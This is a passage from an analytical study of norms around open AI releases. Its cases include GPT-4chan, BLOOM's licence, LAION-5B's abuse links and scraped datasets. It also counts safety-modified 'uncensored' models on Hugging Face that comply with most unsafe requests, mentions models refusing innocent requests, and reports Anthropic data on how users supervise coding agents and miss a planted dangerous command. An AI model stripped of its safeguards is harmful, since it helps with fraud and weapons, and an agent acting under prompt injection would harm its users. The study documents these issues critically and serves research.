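EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* acknowledges that people had raised safety concerns many times, and gives three answers. The first is that some safety research, such as studying how a model works internally, requires access to the model, and researchers without much money should be able to do this work before models become truly dangerous. The second is that OpenAI did more than 99 per cent of the damage when it published the GPT-3 paper, which showed that anyone with enough money could build such a model. The third is that delay doesn't cure disinformation,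 and society has to learn to cope with machine-written text as it did with Photoshop.

Later work supports the first answer, since many researchers have used EleutherAI's models to study how language models learn. The second depends on the assumption that the worst 1 per cent of dangerous actors cause over 99 per cent of the damage and can afford models of their own. If so, a free model adds little to the danger. But the assumption leaves out people with harmful plans and little money, who benefit from a free model just as poor researchers do.

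EleutherAI did rule out releasing a model of unprecedented size, "say one quadrillion parameters", because nobody could know what it might do. That is about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, so this limit did not exclude any model the volunteers could have built.

Critics of these releases had no power over the people who made them. Cloud companies gave EleutherAI computing power, and EleutherAI now reports over 100 million downloads. Stella Biderman, who leads it, told the US Senate that OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-3 had stifled research on the capabilities, limitations and biases of such models. Much of the wider open-source community agreed. François and colleagues mention a 2023 letter in which more than 1,800 signatories declared that for AI safety "openness is an antidote not a poison".

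Discussion within the server was public by default, so newcomers could read a project's whole history and see how its members behaved. Phang and colleagues knew of people with little background who were leading projects within weeks. They also saw a drawback in that members thought carefully about releasing a major model but couldn't examine every conversation, and so relied on "community norms" to keep dangerous information from spreading. Phang and colleagues gave no evidence on how well this worked.

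EleutherAI became a non-profit institute in 2023, and safety is now one of its three main areas of work. Its best-known safety result is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper that Kyle O'Brien and colleagues wrote with partners including the UK's AI Security Institute. In a blog post about the paper, EleutherAI explains that refusal training and input filters are fragile, and can plausibly work only when users must go through an interface that the developer monitors.

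The researchers therefore removed documents about biological weapons and related topics before training. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. Filtering was more than ten times as effective at preventing this as existing safeguards added after training, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody puts in its prompt or it finds with a search tool. An attacker with more text and patience than the researchers might also get further.

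EleutherAI says it made this change of emphasis because others had begun to publish large models, and it turned to the questions those models raised. It doesn't credit its critics with the change. The researchers published the filtered models too, so filtering was a precaution that a community devoted to sharing could adopt without sharing less.

Some companies are taking similar precautions. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* cites the filtering work in a call for better ways to identify hazardous training data. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how four outside organizations tested its Inkling model before release. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds little research on safety tools made specifically for open-weight models. Leahy later founded a safety company and, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*,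 is now US director of ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI.

### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes popular YouTube videos about machine learning, presented a model called GPT-4chan. He had made it by retraining EleutherAI's free model GPT-J on more than three years of posts from a board notorious for racism on the anonymous forum 4chan. He then used bots to post some 15,000 of the model's messages on the same board in a day, without disclosing that a program had written them. He also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where people downloaded it more than 1,000 times.

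Lauren Oakden-Rayner, who studies the safety of medical AI, objected that Yannic Kilcher had experimented on people without their consent, and that no ethics board would have allowed it. Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University wrote a public letter condemning the deployment, which about 360 people signed. The signatories accepted that training a model on toxic speech could be justified, for example to detect it, and focused their criticism on the decision to let the bots post. They also conceded that AI researchers had no agreed norms for releasing such models, and were trying to establish one by condemning the first conspicuous violation.

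Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, disapproved of the bots, but the company at first kept the model available for research and disabled only its browser demo. It later blocked downloads altogether.

Kilcher called the stunt a prank and challenged his critics to name one person it had harmed. His defenders said that the board's users read far worse every day, and that hundreds of academics denouncing one YouTuber looked like a pile-on. They also argued that the model had scientific value because it beat GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness, which suggested that the test was flawed.

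The challenge to name someone the bots had harmed was hard to meet, but that is weak evidence that the bots were harmless, because nobody followed up with the anonymous people who had argued with them. Comparing the model's posts with the board's usual ones also ignores what someone who downloaded the model might do with it on a more civil forum. The finding about the truthfulness test was interesting, but Kilcher could have published it without running the bots or releasing the model.

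Kilcher didn't recant, and copies of the model continued to circulate on other sites. The letter may have discouraged imitators, but there is no way to count how many.

### BigScience writes its rules first

Kilcher broke no licence by running his bots, because EleutherAI published GPT-J on terms that allow any use. BigScience, a larger volunteer group that Hugging Face helped to organize, set stricter terms for BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters. More than 1,000 researchers worked on the project between May 2021 and July 2022, and they agreed on an ethical charter and a behavioural-use licence before they released the model.

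*Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023) explains how these documents were meant to work with BLOOM's model card. The charter covers how people *ought* to use the model, the licence how they *shall* use it, and the model card how they *can*. Members wrote the charter by consensus, and anyone who disagreed with a value had the right to object. The charter commits them to openness and responsibility, and promises to release the model openly "taking into account the risks".

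The project's charter did not bind outsiders, so the licence turned its values into terms of use. Anyone could use, study and share BLOOM, except for prohibited purposes such as giving medical advice and predicting crimes. Anyone who passed on the model or a modified version had to impose at least the same restrictions on the next user. The model card described what BLOOM could do and where it failed, so users could see what to avoid and the licence's drafters could see which uses to forbid.

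Members were also supposed to use each document to correct the others. For example, the charter lists reproducibility as a value, the licence supports it by letting outsiders study and reuse the model, and the model card lists the hardware they would need. At two bytes per parameter, BLOOM takes up 352 gigabytes, about 15 times the memory of a good home graphics card. A member who read the model card could therefore point out that most hobbyists couldn't do what the charter promised, and ask the group to change the value or the model.

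BLOOM's licence also forbade publishing the model's text without stating clearly that a machine had written it. If Kilcher had built his bots on BLOOM, he would have broken that rule thousands of times, though perhaps no one would have stopped him. German courts have enforced open-source licences, but someone has to sue, and a network of volunteers that has finished its project is unlikely to.

Open-source advocates objected that a licence forbidding particular uses isn't open source, for the same reason that the face-swapping project refused to limit Freedom 0. They could refuse to call the licence open source, but they could do little else. Other developers soon borrowed the idea. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion under a similar licence in August 2022. BigCode, a related project for models that write code, used one that also required anyone sharing a modified version to publish a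 model card at least as good as the original.

Pistilli and colleagues hoped that such restrictions would become a community norm, so that users would know what to respect without reading the small print. They all worked for Hugging Face, which paid for the research. They say the framework's effectiveness still needs study, and their account explains what the three documents were for but does not show whether they changed anyone's behaviour. Licence terms also tend to disappear as people modify and repost models.

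BigScience shows that a large volunteer group can agree on limits in advance, though it had unusual advantages, including a public supercomputer in France and staff who worked on ethics and law. Phang and colleagues also note that BigScience paid little attention to the catastrophic risks that worried many people at EleutherAI.

### LAION's images

Stable Diffusion's training images came from a catalogue made by another group of volunteers. In 2022, LAION, a German non-profit that also grew out of a Discord server, published LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, with their captions. LAION did not store the images, but anyone could use the links to download them and train a model.

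In 2021 Abeba Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe reported that a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B contained pornography, images of rape and racist stereotypes. LAION kept the predecessor online, but it added scores to LAION-5B's links estimating how likely each picture was to be unsafe, and released its detector for sexual images.

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B included links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. He used LAION's own scores to find likely candidates, then compared them with databases of digital fingerprints from known abuse images. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organizations helped confirm 1,008 of them. LAION took its datasets down at once. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child-protection groups in Britain and Canada.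 It also gave people with the old version a way to find and delete the same entries.

Volunteers were unlikely to find these links by browsing. There were 2,236 among 5.85 billion, so someone who looked at 100,000 random pictures would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing even one. A systematic search required fingerprint databases that few outsiders may use, and viewing such images can be a crime in many countries. However, LAION could have asked a child-protection group to check the links before the first release, as it did before the second.

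Openness helped here too, since Thiel could inspect LAION-5B only because it was public. The datasets behind many commercial image generators may contain similar material, and outsiders have no way to check. But openness also meant that people LAION couldn't identify had the links, and some had already trained models on them. Thiel recommended that sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless the models had safeguards. The company Runway removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024 without explanation, and other people soon posted replacements.

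### The fan-fiction dataset of 2025

A more recent dispute concerned a dataset that a Hugging Face user called nyuuzyou uploaded in spring 2025. It contained the text of about 12.6 million works from Archive of Our Own, a free, volunteer-run library of fan fiction. The dataset included nearly everything on the site that people could read without logging in.

The writers discovered the dataset in April and posted many complaints on forums. Many had shared their stories for years on the understanding that nobody would exploit them. The archive's parent organization sent a copyright notice to Hugging Face, which disabled access to the dataset. The uploader formally disputed the notice and reportedly posted the collection on other sites.

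This was a clash between two groups' norms. Many people who build datasets think anyone may collect public text. Fan writers also believe in sharing, but they expect readers to respect a writer's purpose in sharing. The uploader did not depend on the writers' approval, so their anger had little effect until it led to a legal notice to a company. Many writers responded by restricting their stories to registered users, which made a large public library less open.

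In an earlier case, from November 2024, Daniel van Strien, who worked at Hugging Face, published a dataset of one million Bluesky posts for research. Users were furious, and he removed it within about a day and apologized for collecting the posts without consent. Other people then published larger datasets, including one of two million posts, and some did so partly to annoy those who had complained.

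The disputes over fan fiction and Bluesky posts were about consent, not about whether the material could help someone build a weapon. They are therefore a better guide to how informal sanctions work than to how communities handle severe danger.

### When criticism was enough

| Release | Main pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Leahy's copy of GPT-2 | Conversations before the release date | He withheld the model |
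| Gokaslan and Cohen's copy | OpenAI's example | They published |
| EleutherAI's early models | Repeated safety objections | It published and gave its reasons |
| GPT-4chan | A public letter and a platform's block | Kilcher stood by it, and Hugging Face stopped downloads |
| LAION-5B | Evidence of illegal images | LAION withdrew and cleaned it |
| Bluesky posts | Angry users | Van Strien withdrew them, and others posted more |
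| Fan-fiction dataset | A copyright notice to the platform | Hugging Face blocked it, and the uploader fought back |

Leahy and van Strien backed down in response to criticism alone. Both used their own names, wanted the respect of people who disagreed with them, and lost little by backing down. Kilcher also used his own name, but he was addressing his viewers and did not have to work with most of the academics who signed the letter. If he did not care about their expectations, more signatures would have made little difference.

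LAION offers the best comparison, because one group faced two sets of critics. It kept its dataset online after complaints about pornography and racism, but withdrew it after the report on child abuse. The second report was more specific, but it also concerned material that is illegal almost everywhere. LAION's volunteers were presumably horrified and probably also feared prosecution, so we can't attribute the withdrawal to a norm alone.

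Platforms had power over Kilcher and nyuuzyou because both wanted an easy way to reach many people. Hugging Face could make their files harder to find, but it could not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded. Google had a stronger kind of power in the GPT-2 cases because it lent computers to Leahy and to Gokaslan and Cohen at Brown, and a lender can refuse before a model exists. Google did not use this power to prevent publication, and Gokaslan and Cohen noted that the loan did not mean Google endorsed their views.

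EleutherAI released its early models despite criticism, and no platform stopped it. The developers had a considered argument for release and plenty of support, and the companies that could have refused to help were donors. Critics were asking the developers to break their own community's norm and follow someone else's.

These seven cases differ in so many ways that any explanation of them is tentative. They are also a biased sample, because people remember releases that caused controversy, while an engineer who drops a risky project after a friend expresses doubt leaves no record. For example, if 100 people consider publishing a dangerous model, 90 might decide against it because their peers would disapprove. The other ten publish, and two of them withdraw their models after a public outcry. A historian who knows only about the ten releases would conclude that disapproval works a fifth of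 the time, when it actually changed what 92 of the 100 people did.

Leahy and the pair from Brown are well known for replicating GPT-2, but most of the groups that told OpenAI they had done so never published a copy or an essay about their decision. Some may have held back out of respect for OpenAI's request. Others may have wanted to keep a valuable system to themselves, since OpenAI mentioned that these conversations involved proprietary work. Their silence alone is therefore not evidence that they were following a safety norm.

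Violations that attract little attention are also missing from the record. Kilcher made a video about his model and gave it a name likely to attract press coverage. Someone who uploads a more dangerous model under a dull name, to an audience of forty people, may never be criticized.

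## Counts from model-sharing sites

Model-sharing sites also count the uploads that nobody argued about, which case reports leave out. Hugging Face, the main site, had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025, according to its *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026). By September 2026, when the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy the company, Hugging Face had more than 18 million users and 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026).

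### Who distributes the models

Independent developers' models now get about as many downloads on Hugging Face as companies' models do. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) traced downloads from the site between June 2020 and August 2025. Models from people with no stated affiliation rose from 17 per cent of downloads in the years up to 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025, while companies' share fell from 69 to 37 per cent. Most of the change came in 2023, after Stable Diffusion was released and thousands of hobbyists began posting their own adaptations of it. The independents' share has barely moved since 2024.

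Much of the traffic on Hugging Face is automated. Some software downloads an old model every time its developers run automatic tests, whether or not anybody uses it. Hugging Face therefore gave Longpre and colleagues figures that count at most one download per user, per model, per day. The researchers also dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. This cut the number of models from 1.88 million to 851,000 but removed only 2.4 per cent of the downloads, leaving 2.2 billion. Their main analysis excluded downloads of any model more than a year old.

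Even after this cleaning, download counts don't measure how many people use a model. A developer whose rented cloud machine downloads the same model every working day adds about 250 downloads a year, as many as 250 people who each download it once. *The ATOM Report* (2026), another attempt to track open models, also relies mainly on Hugging Face's download counts, so it isn't an independent check.

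The rise from 17 to 39 per cent rests on a smaller sample. Longpre and colleagues took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks and hired people to label them. This gave them 2,875 models, which accounted for 49.6 per cent of all downloads. (Hugging Face's report attributes the 49.6 per cent to 200 models, apparently by misreading this method.) The figures therefore describe popular models, and we can infer little from them about hobbyists' models that few people download.

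Many of the new distributors don't train models. Three online groups that mostly convert other people's models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22 per cent of downloads of recent models. A researcher can credit the download of a converted copy to either the group that converted it or the company that trained the original, and Longpre and colleagues did each in different analyses. Converters matter a good deal for safety norms because they decide whether the model card and the licence are included with the copy.

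### Counting safety-modified models

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for words that people use to advertise safety-modified models, such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered". Removing image generators and other unsuitable results left 8,608 repositories (the pages that hold a model's files) from 1,303 accounts. By September 2025 these repositories had at least 43 million downloads in total, compared with 38 million for one ordinary language model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

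A search like this misses models whose refusals were removed if their descriptions don't say so. It also includes some models that may be harmless, because "roleplay" was a search term and a model trained to write fiction may still refuse everything it refused before.

Sokhansanj then tested 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones with 50 unsafe requests, on subjects such as fraud and election disinformation. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0 per cent of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2 per cent. A language model classified the answers. In a sample of 300, its classification of whether a model had complied differed from Sokhansanj's only once.

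The gap is large enough to show that many of these models match their labels. But 80 per cent isn't an estimate for all 8,608 repositories, because Sokhansanj chose the best candidate from each model family, favouring large and recent models that looked modified. The unmodified group had only five models, one of which complied with 39 per cent of the requests while the other four averaged about 14 per cent. The test also counted partial answers as compliance and didn't measure whether the instructions would have worked.

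A few accounts supply most of the downloads. In his detailed results, Sokhansanj reports that the top five of 1,303 accounts had 60.6 per cent of downloads and the top 20 had 85.8 per cent. His abstract understates this concentration by attributing over 60 per cent of downloads to the top 5 per cent of providers. That would be about 65 accounts, whose share must be higher than that of the top 20.

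Later counts each describe something different, so they don't form a trend. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gathered 17,727 candidate repositories published between January 2024 and March 2026 and used a language model to sort them, without checking the results by hand. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that the number of models made by one popular method had grown tenfold since 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives a figure for July.

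| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj, September 2025 | Language-model repositories that match a list of words, including "roleplay" | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs, March 2026 | Repositories linked to removing safeguards, including copies and datasets | 12,360 |
| 10a Labs, March 2026 | Original safety-modified models only | 3,471 |
| NPR, May 2026 | Models made by one method | Over 6,000 |
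| Stokel-Walker, July 2026 | Models with any of three labels | Over 6,500 |

NPR's two figures at least use the same definition. Hugging Face as a whole roughly doubled in 2025, so a tenfold rise probably means that these models became more common relative to others, unless people just became more willing to use the label.

### Small shares and fast growth

The 8,608 safety-modified repositories that Sokhansanj counted made up about 0.4 per cent of the models on Hugging Face. The share is low partly because many of the other models, such as those that recognize speech or classify images, have no refusals to remove.

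A fairer comparison would use only adapted language models. Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. About 3,800 of the 12,360 repositories in 10a Labs' report come from Qwen, judging by the report's percentages, which is about 3 per cent of all Qwen derivatives. On either measure, nearly everyone who adapts a model keeps its refusals. This is weak evidence of a norm against removing them, though, because a hobbyist who only wants to improve a model's Finnish has no reason to do so.

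The growth is equally hard to interpret. Before November 2025, people published about 89 original safety-modified models a month. Then a free tool automated most of the work, and the rate rose to about 338 a month. The number of accounts that had made at least one rose from roughly 640 to 1,055. Many of the newcomers may have approved of such models all along but lacked the skill to make one. In Granovetter's model, a change in difficulty can have the same effect as a change in thresholds, and upload dates alone aren't enough to tell which one changed.

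10a Labs also looked for applications built on these models and found 1,643 on GitHub. It classed 25 per cent as explicitly malicious and the other 75 per cent as ambiguous. The summary doesn't report any as harmless, although 16 per cent of the applications process documents. The "malicious" group includes fraud and malware tools, but also applications for producing any content that exploits the lack of safeguards. Most of the projects are obscure, with about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes) between them, or about seven each. But 110 of them mention the messaging service Telegram, where one person's download can serve many people who never download the model themselves, so download counts can understate the number of users as well as overstate it.

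How openly people do this may be the most telling detail about the spread of norms. They put "uncensored" in the title, which they probably wouldn't do if they feared their peers' disapproval. One account, which 10a Labs credits with 36 per cent of all the compressed copies, takes public requests for models to convert, and its request page has about 3,000 discussions. Fred Moore's questionnaire served a similar purpose for the Homebrew Computer Club.

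### The modifiers' case

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the tool that automated the work, calls what he removes "censorship". He told NPR that an AI model is a system for finding and processing information, much like a search engine, and that criminals will use it as they use other tools. He mainly objects that a handful of companies decide what everyone may ask, which he says creates a "stifling intellectual climate". He also fears that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

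This argument has some merit. Models do refuse innocent requests, and a novelist or a security researcher may meet such refusals every day. Companies also train models to satisfy governments. Some of Sokhansanj's requests test compliance with Chinese rules on social stability, and many people outside China would see nothing wrong with a model that ignores those rules. NPR's other interviewees mention police officers who simulate terrorist attacks and researchers who use unrestricted models to catch criminals. Someone who runs a model at home for her own use may also reasonably say that it is nobody else's business.

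However, people who modify a model to escape one annoying refusal usually lose the others too. In Sokhansanj's test, compliance rose in every category of harm, and in the category that included scams it rose from almost nothing to over 75 per cent. The comparison with a search engine also leaves out the encouragement a model can give. Samuel Hunter, a researcher on counterterrorism, told NPR it was jarring to watch a modified model cheerfully praise a user's plan to build a bomb, and worried about how this might affect someone with no other company. Weidmann's argument about power is strongest for models that help people write, organize or study. It is much weaker for help with weapons, because ordinary people gain no protection from the powerful when strangers can get the same help.

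Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that making the modified model available to everyone was different. This difference matters less as safeguards become easier to remove. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make one removal method possible, said he felt "a bit torn" about such models.

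None of this evidence shows how many people modify models for each motive. NPR found a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room and a recommendation on a cybercrime forum, but these are anecdotes, and people run the models on their own machines, where nobody can observe their use. Only a survey of the uploaders would help much, and those with the worst motives would be the least likely to answer.

### What model cards leave out

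A hobbyist who posts a modified model could at least warn the next user. For *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024) collected 2,347 documents from Hugging Face and GitHub. Most were model cards from Hugging Face's 2,000 most downloaded models in December 2023. The researchers searched the documents for words related to ethics, then read a sample of the results to see how many were relevant. The search flagged 656 of the 1,869 Hugging Face cards, but about 36 per cent of the flagged cards they sampled had nothing to do with ethics. That leaves roughly 420 relevant cards, or 22 per cent of the total. The share is probably lower among obscure models.

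Gao and colleagues analysed 265 documents in detail, after excluding those whose ethical passages nearly duplicated others. About half mentioned risks in the model's behaviour, but many of these passages were too vague to use. Of the mentions of biased output, 38 per cent didn't identify which group the bias might affect. Only 28 per cent of the documents gave the next developer any advice on reducing the risks, and a third of that advice was along the lines of taking "appropriate" measures. About a fifth suggested something concrete, such as filtering the model's inputs and outputs.

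Some cards did much better. One included code that shows how the model's predictions differ for men and women, and another had a table of the model's accuracy for different groups. Developers can act on this information, while a sentence saying that the model may be biased mainly protects its author.

The copying that Gao and colleagues set aside shows how a convention spreads. One sentence about research on bias, with the same two citations, appeared in 21 of the documents. People had evidently learned that a respectable model card has a passage on ethics, and copied one. But the convention is about how a card looks, and an author can follow it without testing anything. A count also can't show whether better cards would change what users do. That requires experiments, such as one in which researchers added cards to models that lacked them.

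These data are from 2023, but later figures on a related kind of openness are no better. In Longpre and colleagues' sample, models with available training data fell from 79 per cent of downloads in the years up to 2022 to about 39 per cent in 2025. This share could have fallen because users moved to models whose makers had never published their data, even if no developer became more secretive.

### How licence terms disappear

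Behavioural-use licences, such as the one BigScience wrote for BLOOM, rely on each user to pass the restrictions on. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, checked how often this happens. They took popular models from Hugging Face, searched GitHub for software that mentions them, and analysed the code to confirm that it ran the model. This gave them 136,375 projects. They then compared each model's licence with the licences in each project that used it.

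By the study's rules, 35.5 per cent of 362,424 links between a model and a project broke the model's licence. Licences written specially for AI, which often forbid particular uses, fared worst. Only 0.4 per cent of links from models with such a licence led to a project with the same kind of licence. Most of the projects used a permissive licence, which lets anyone do nearly anything with the code.

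The result depends heavily on the rules used. When Jewitt and colleagues applied two older sets of rules to the same kind of link, they found violations in only 1.1 and 3.2 per cent of cases. They argue that the older rules were designed for ordinary software and don't cover the terms of AI licences. This is a good reason to prefer their rules, but a lawyer might still dispute some of the violations. A programmer who writes a small application that fetches a model from Hugging Face may never pass on the model, and the permissive licence she chooses covers only her own code. Whether she must repeat the model's terms depends on the wording of its licence. A missing clause also doesn't mean that anyone has done what the clause forbids.

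Still, the next person to copy that application will see a permissive licence and may never learn that the model inside it came with conditions. Jewitt and colleagues estimate that developers could fix 86.4 per cent of the conflicts by choosing a different licence for their project. That takes a few minutes, so the effort of complying can't explain much of the neglect. Ignorance of the terms may well explain more. Pistilli and colleagues hoped that BLOOM's restrictions would become a community norm, but the files people publish show little sign of that for AI licences in general.

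### What the platforms can do

Unlike a maintainer or critic, a site that hosts models can delete a model, make people accept conditions before they download it, or switch off its one-click demo. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) found that the companies running these sites were largely writing their own rules, because neither social media laws nor AI laws covered them. When Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan in 2022, it had no content policy that fitted the case.

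Gorwa and Veale argue that models are harder to moderate than posts or videos. A moderator can look at a picture and decide whether it breaks the rules, but a model is a tool that can make millions of pictures, some harmless and some not, and its uploader may not have intended the harmful ones.

For *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image generators. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, with almost 15 million downloads. The people imitated included Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. The researchers also labelled by hand 2,083 models that imitate real people on Civitai and Hugging Face, and 96 per cent of them imitated women.

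Hugging Face prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents, but Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of consent in any model card they examined. Civitai banned sexual or suggestive portrayals of real people but didn't clearly ban models that could produce them, so an uploader could comply by choosing modest sample pictures. Civitai's rule seems to have changed what people wrote about their models more than what they made. Nearly 5,000 of the celebrity models had the tag "sexy", but only 77 had the tag "nude".

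Among the Stable Diffusion adaptations the researchers checked, 11 per cent of those on Civitai imitated real people, compared with 0.3 per cent on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's stricter rule may have helped, but the comparison can't isolate its effect, because Civitai attracts people who make pictures for fun and the researchers looked there only at the type of adaptation that most deepfake makers use. For the newer image generator Flux, the figure on Hugging Face was 14.5 per cent under the same rule. *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) suggests that the problem persisted there into July 2026.

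One rule Civitai enforced well was its ban on photorealistic depictions of children. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce them, and the site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models made for child abuse images. The law and nearly everyone's moral views supported the ban, so its success may not carry over to rules that many users resent.

Money earned on the site can't have been much of a motive for uploading the celebrity models. Users could tip one another, but tips for these models totaled about $1,500, or roughly 50 cents for each of the 2,804 uploaders. Half of them uploaded only one model, while one person uploaded 975. A site could therefore remove a fair number of models by banning a few people, as Hawkins and colleagues suggest, but most would remain.

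Hugging Face has a similar problem with hacking. Its policy prohibits models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. In October 2026 it removed a safety-modified model whose name advertised it for cyberattacks, but a month later Stokel-Walker found several others by the same uploader still there, along with models that other people advertised for attacks. The company didn't answer when asked why it had removed only that one. If the name was the reason, uploaders will quickly learn to choose different names, as they seem to have done on Civitai.

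Removing a model doesn't remove its copies. According to 10a Labs, other people had republished the original safety-modified models in compressed form an average of 2.4 times each. Three accounts made 52 per cent of these copies, so a platform would achieve more by acting against them than against hundreds of people who had each made one model. But one of the three had converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, only 364 of them safety-modified, and banning that account would deprive thousands of people of the other models they use. Another of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs believes that further copies survive elsewhere, but doesn't report tracing them.

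Hugging Face isn't the only source of models. Among the GitHub applications, 43 per cent mention Ollama, a separate service that installs a model with one command, and 14 per cent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. New applications began to multiply in mid-2025, as Ollama matured and months before the surge in new models. 10a Labs concludes that convenience matters more than supply. If so, removing a model from one site could deter casual users even if copies remain elsewhere. But AI coding tools improved over the same months and made every kind of application easier to write, so Ollama may explain less of the growth than the timing suggests.

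Nvidia will take over these decisions along with Hugging Face. Huang has promised that the site will stay open to models "from every model builder", and the announcement describes open models as a way to spread AI's benefits. Nvidia also sells the chips that most people use to run them. Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep his tool available if platforms start taking such models down.

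## Records of how developers supervise AI agents

A coding agent that runs on a company's service leaves a record of its commands and whether the user approved them, whereas nobody can watch what people do with a model they have downloaded. Users can read and approve each action before the agent takes it, or let the agent run and step in if they notice something wrong.

Approving an agent's every action is tedious and keeps the developer at her desk. In *Living dangerously with Claude*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to get a difficult piece of software working on an unfamiliar machine. He turned off the permission prompts and had breakfast while the agent worked. It took 40 minutes and needed three more messages from him. He ran it in a container, a kind of *sandbox* (a closed-off environment that limits what a program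 can reach). An agent with the same freedom on an ordinary laptop could delete his files or, after a prompt injection, send his passwords to a stranger.

### More auto-approval, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures for Claude Code from late 2025 and early 2026, when the tool asked for approval by default. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in about 20 per cent of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.

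One explanation for the increase in auto-approval is that users become less cautious, because each session without an accident makes the next approval prompt seem more pointless. The increase was gradual, as Vaughan's theory would predict. Anthropic prefers the explanation that users learn to supervise more effectively. Beginners check every step in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong.

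Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions. When users seemed expert in the task, each of their messages set off about 12 actions, compared with five for novices, and their sessions were more than twice as likely to end in verified success. So people who hand over more work aren't simply careless, which offers some support for the idea that their supervision is better aimed. But this is expertise in the subject, not in supervising agents, and a session can succeed at its task and still leak a password.

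The interruptions are weaker evidence of vigilance than they seem. Anthropic had its model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the five reasons Anthropic lists. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also points out that even experienced users let more than 90 per cent of turns run uninterrupted.

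A user who approves each action can stop an agent by refusing an action as well as by interrupting. Anthropic later reported that users reject 3 per cent of permission prompts. If a turn has five prompts, each with an independent 3 per cent chance of rejection, the user will refuse at least one in about 14 per cent of turns. Turning on auto-approve removes those refusals, so her interruptions could rise from 5 to 9 per cent of turns even as she stops the agent less often overall.

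It's also unclear whether anyone changed their habits. The auto-approval figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so somebody who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have trusted it from the start, and people who had a bad accident may have stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

To settle this, researchers would need to follow the same users over time and record what they were working on when they turned on auto-approve. If users are aiming their supervision better, the records should show them letting the agent run freely on throwaway projects but keeping the prompts on when it can reach customers' data. If they are becoming less cautious, auto-approval should spread from safe work to risky work. One slightly worrying figure from Anthropic is that, among businesses that build their own agents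 on its models, people were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex ones. Complex tasks aren't necessarily dangerous, though, and they have more steps to check.

The most direct test would be to plant a dangerous action and see who catches it. Anthropic has since done part of this.

### A planted command

By the summer of 2026, users were approving 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, gives an earlier figure of 93 per cent. Most commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve those too, so a high approval rate doesn't show that people aren't reading the prompts. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they do object when the question interests them.

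Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, and might have read more carefully if their own files had been at risk. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The decline within a session may be partly due to fatigue and may have nothing to do with norms. Even so, the result makes the February figures look less worrying, because if people who approve each action miss most of the dangerous ones, a user who stops approving gives up less protection than it seems.

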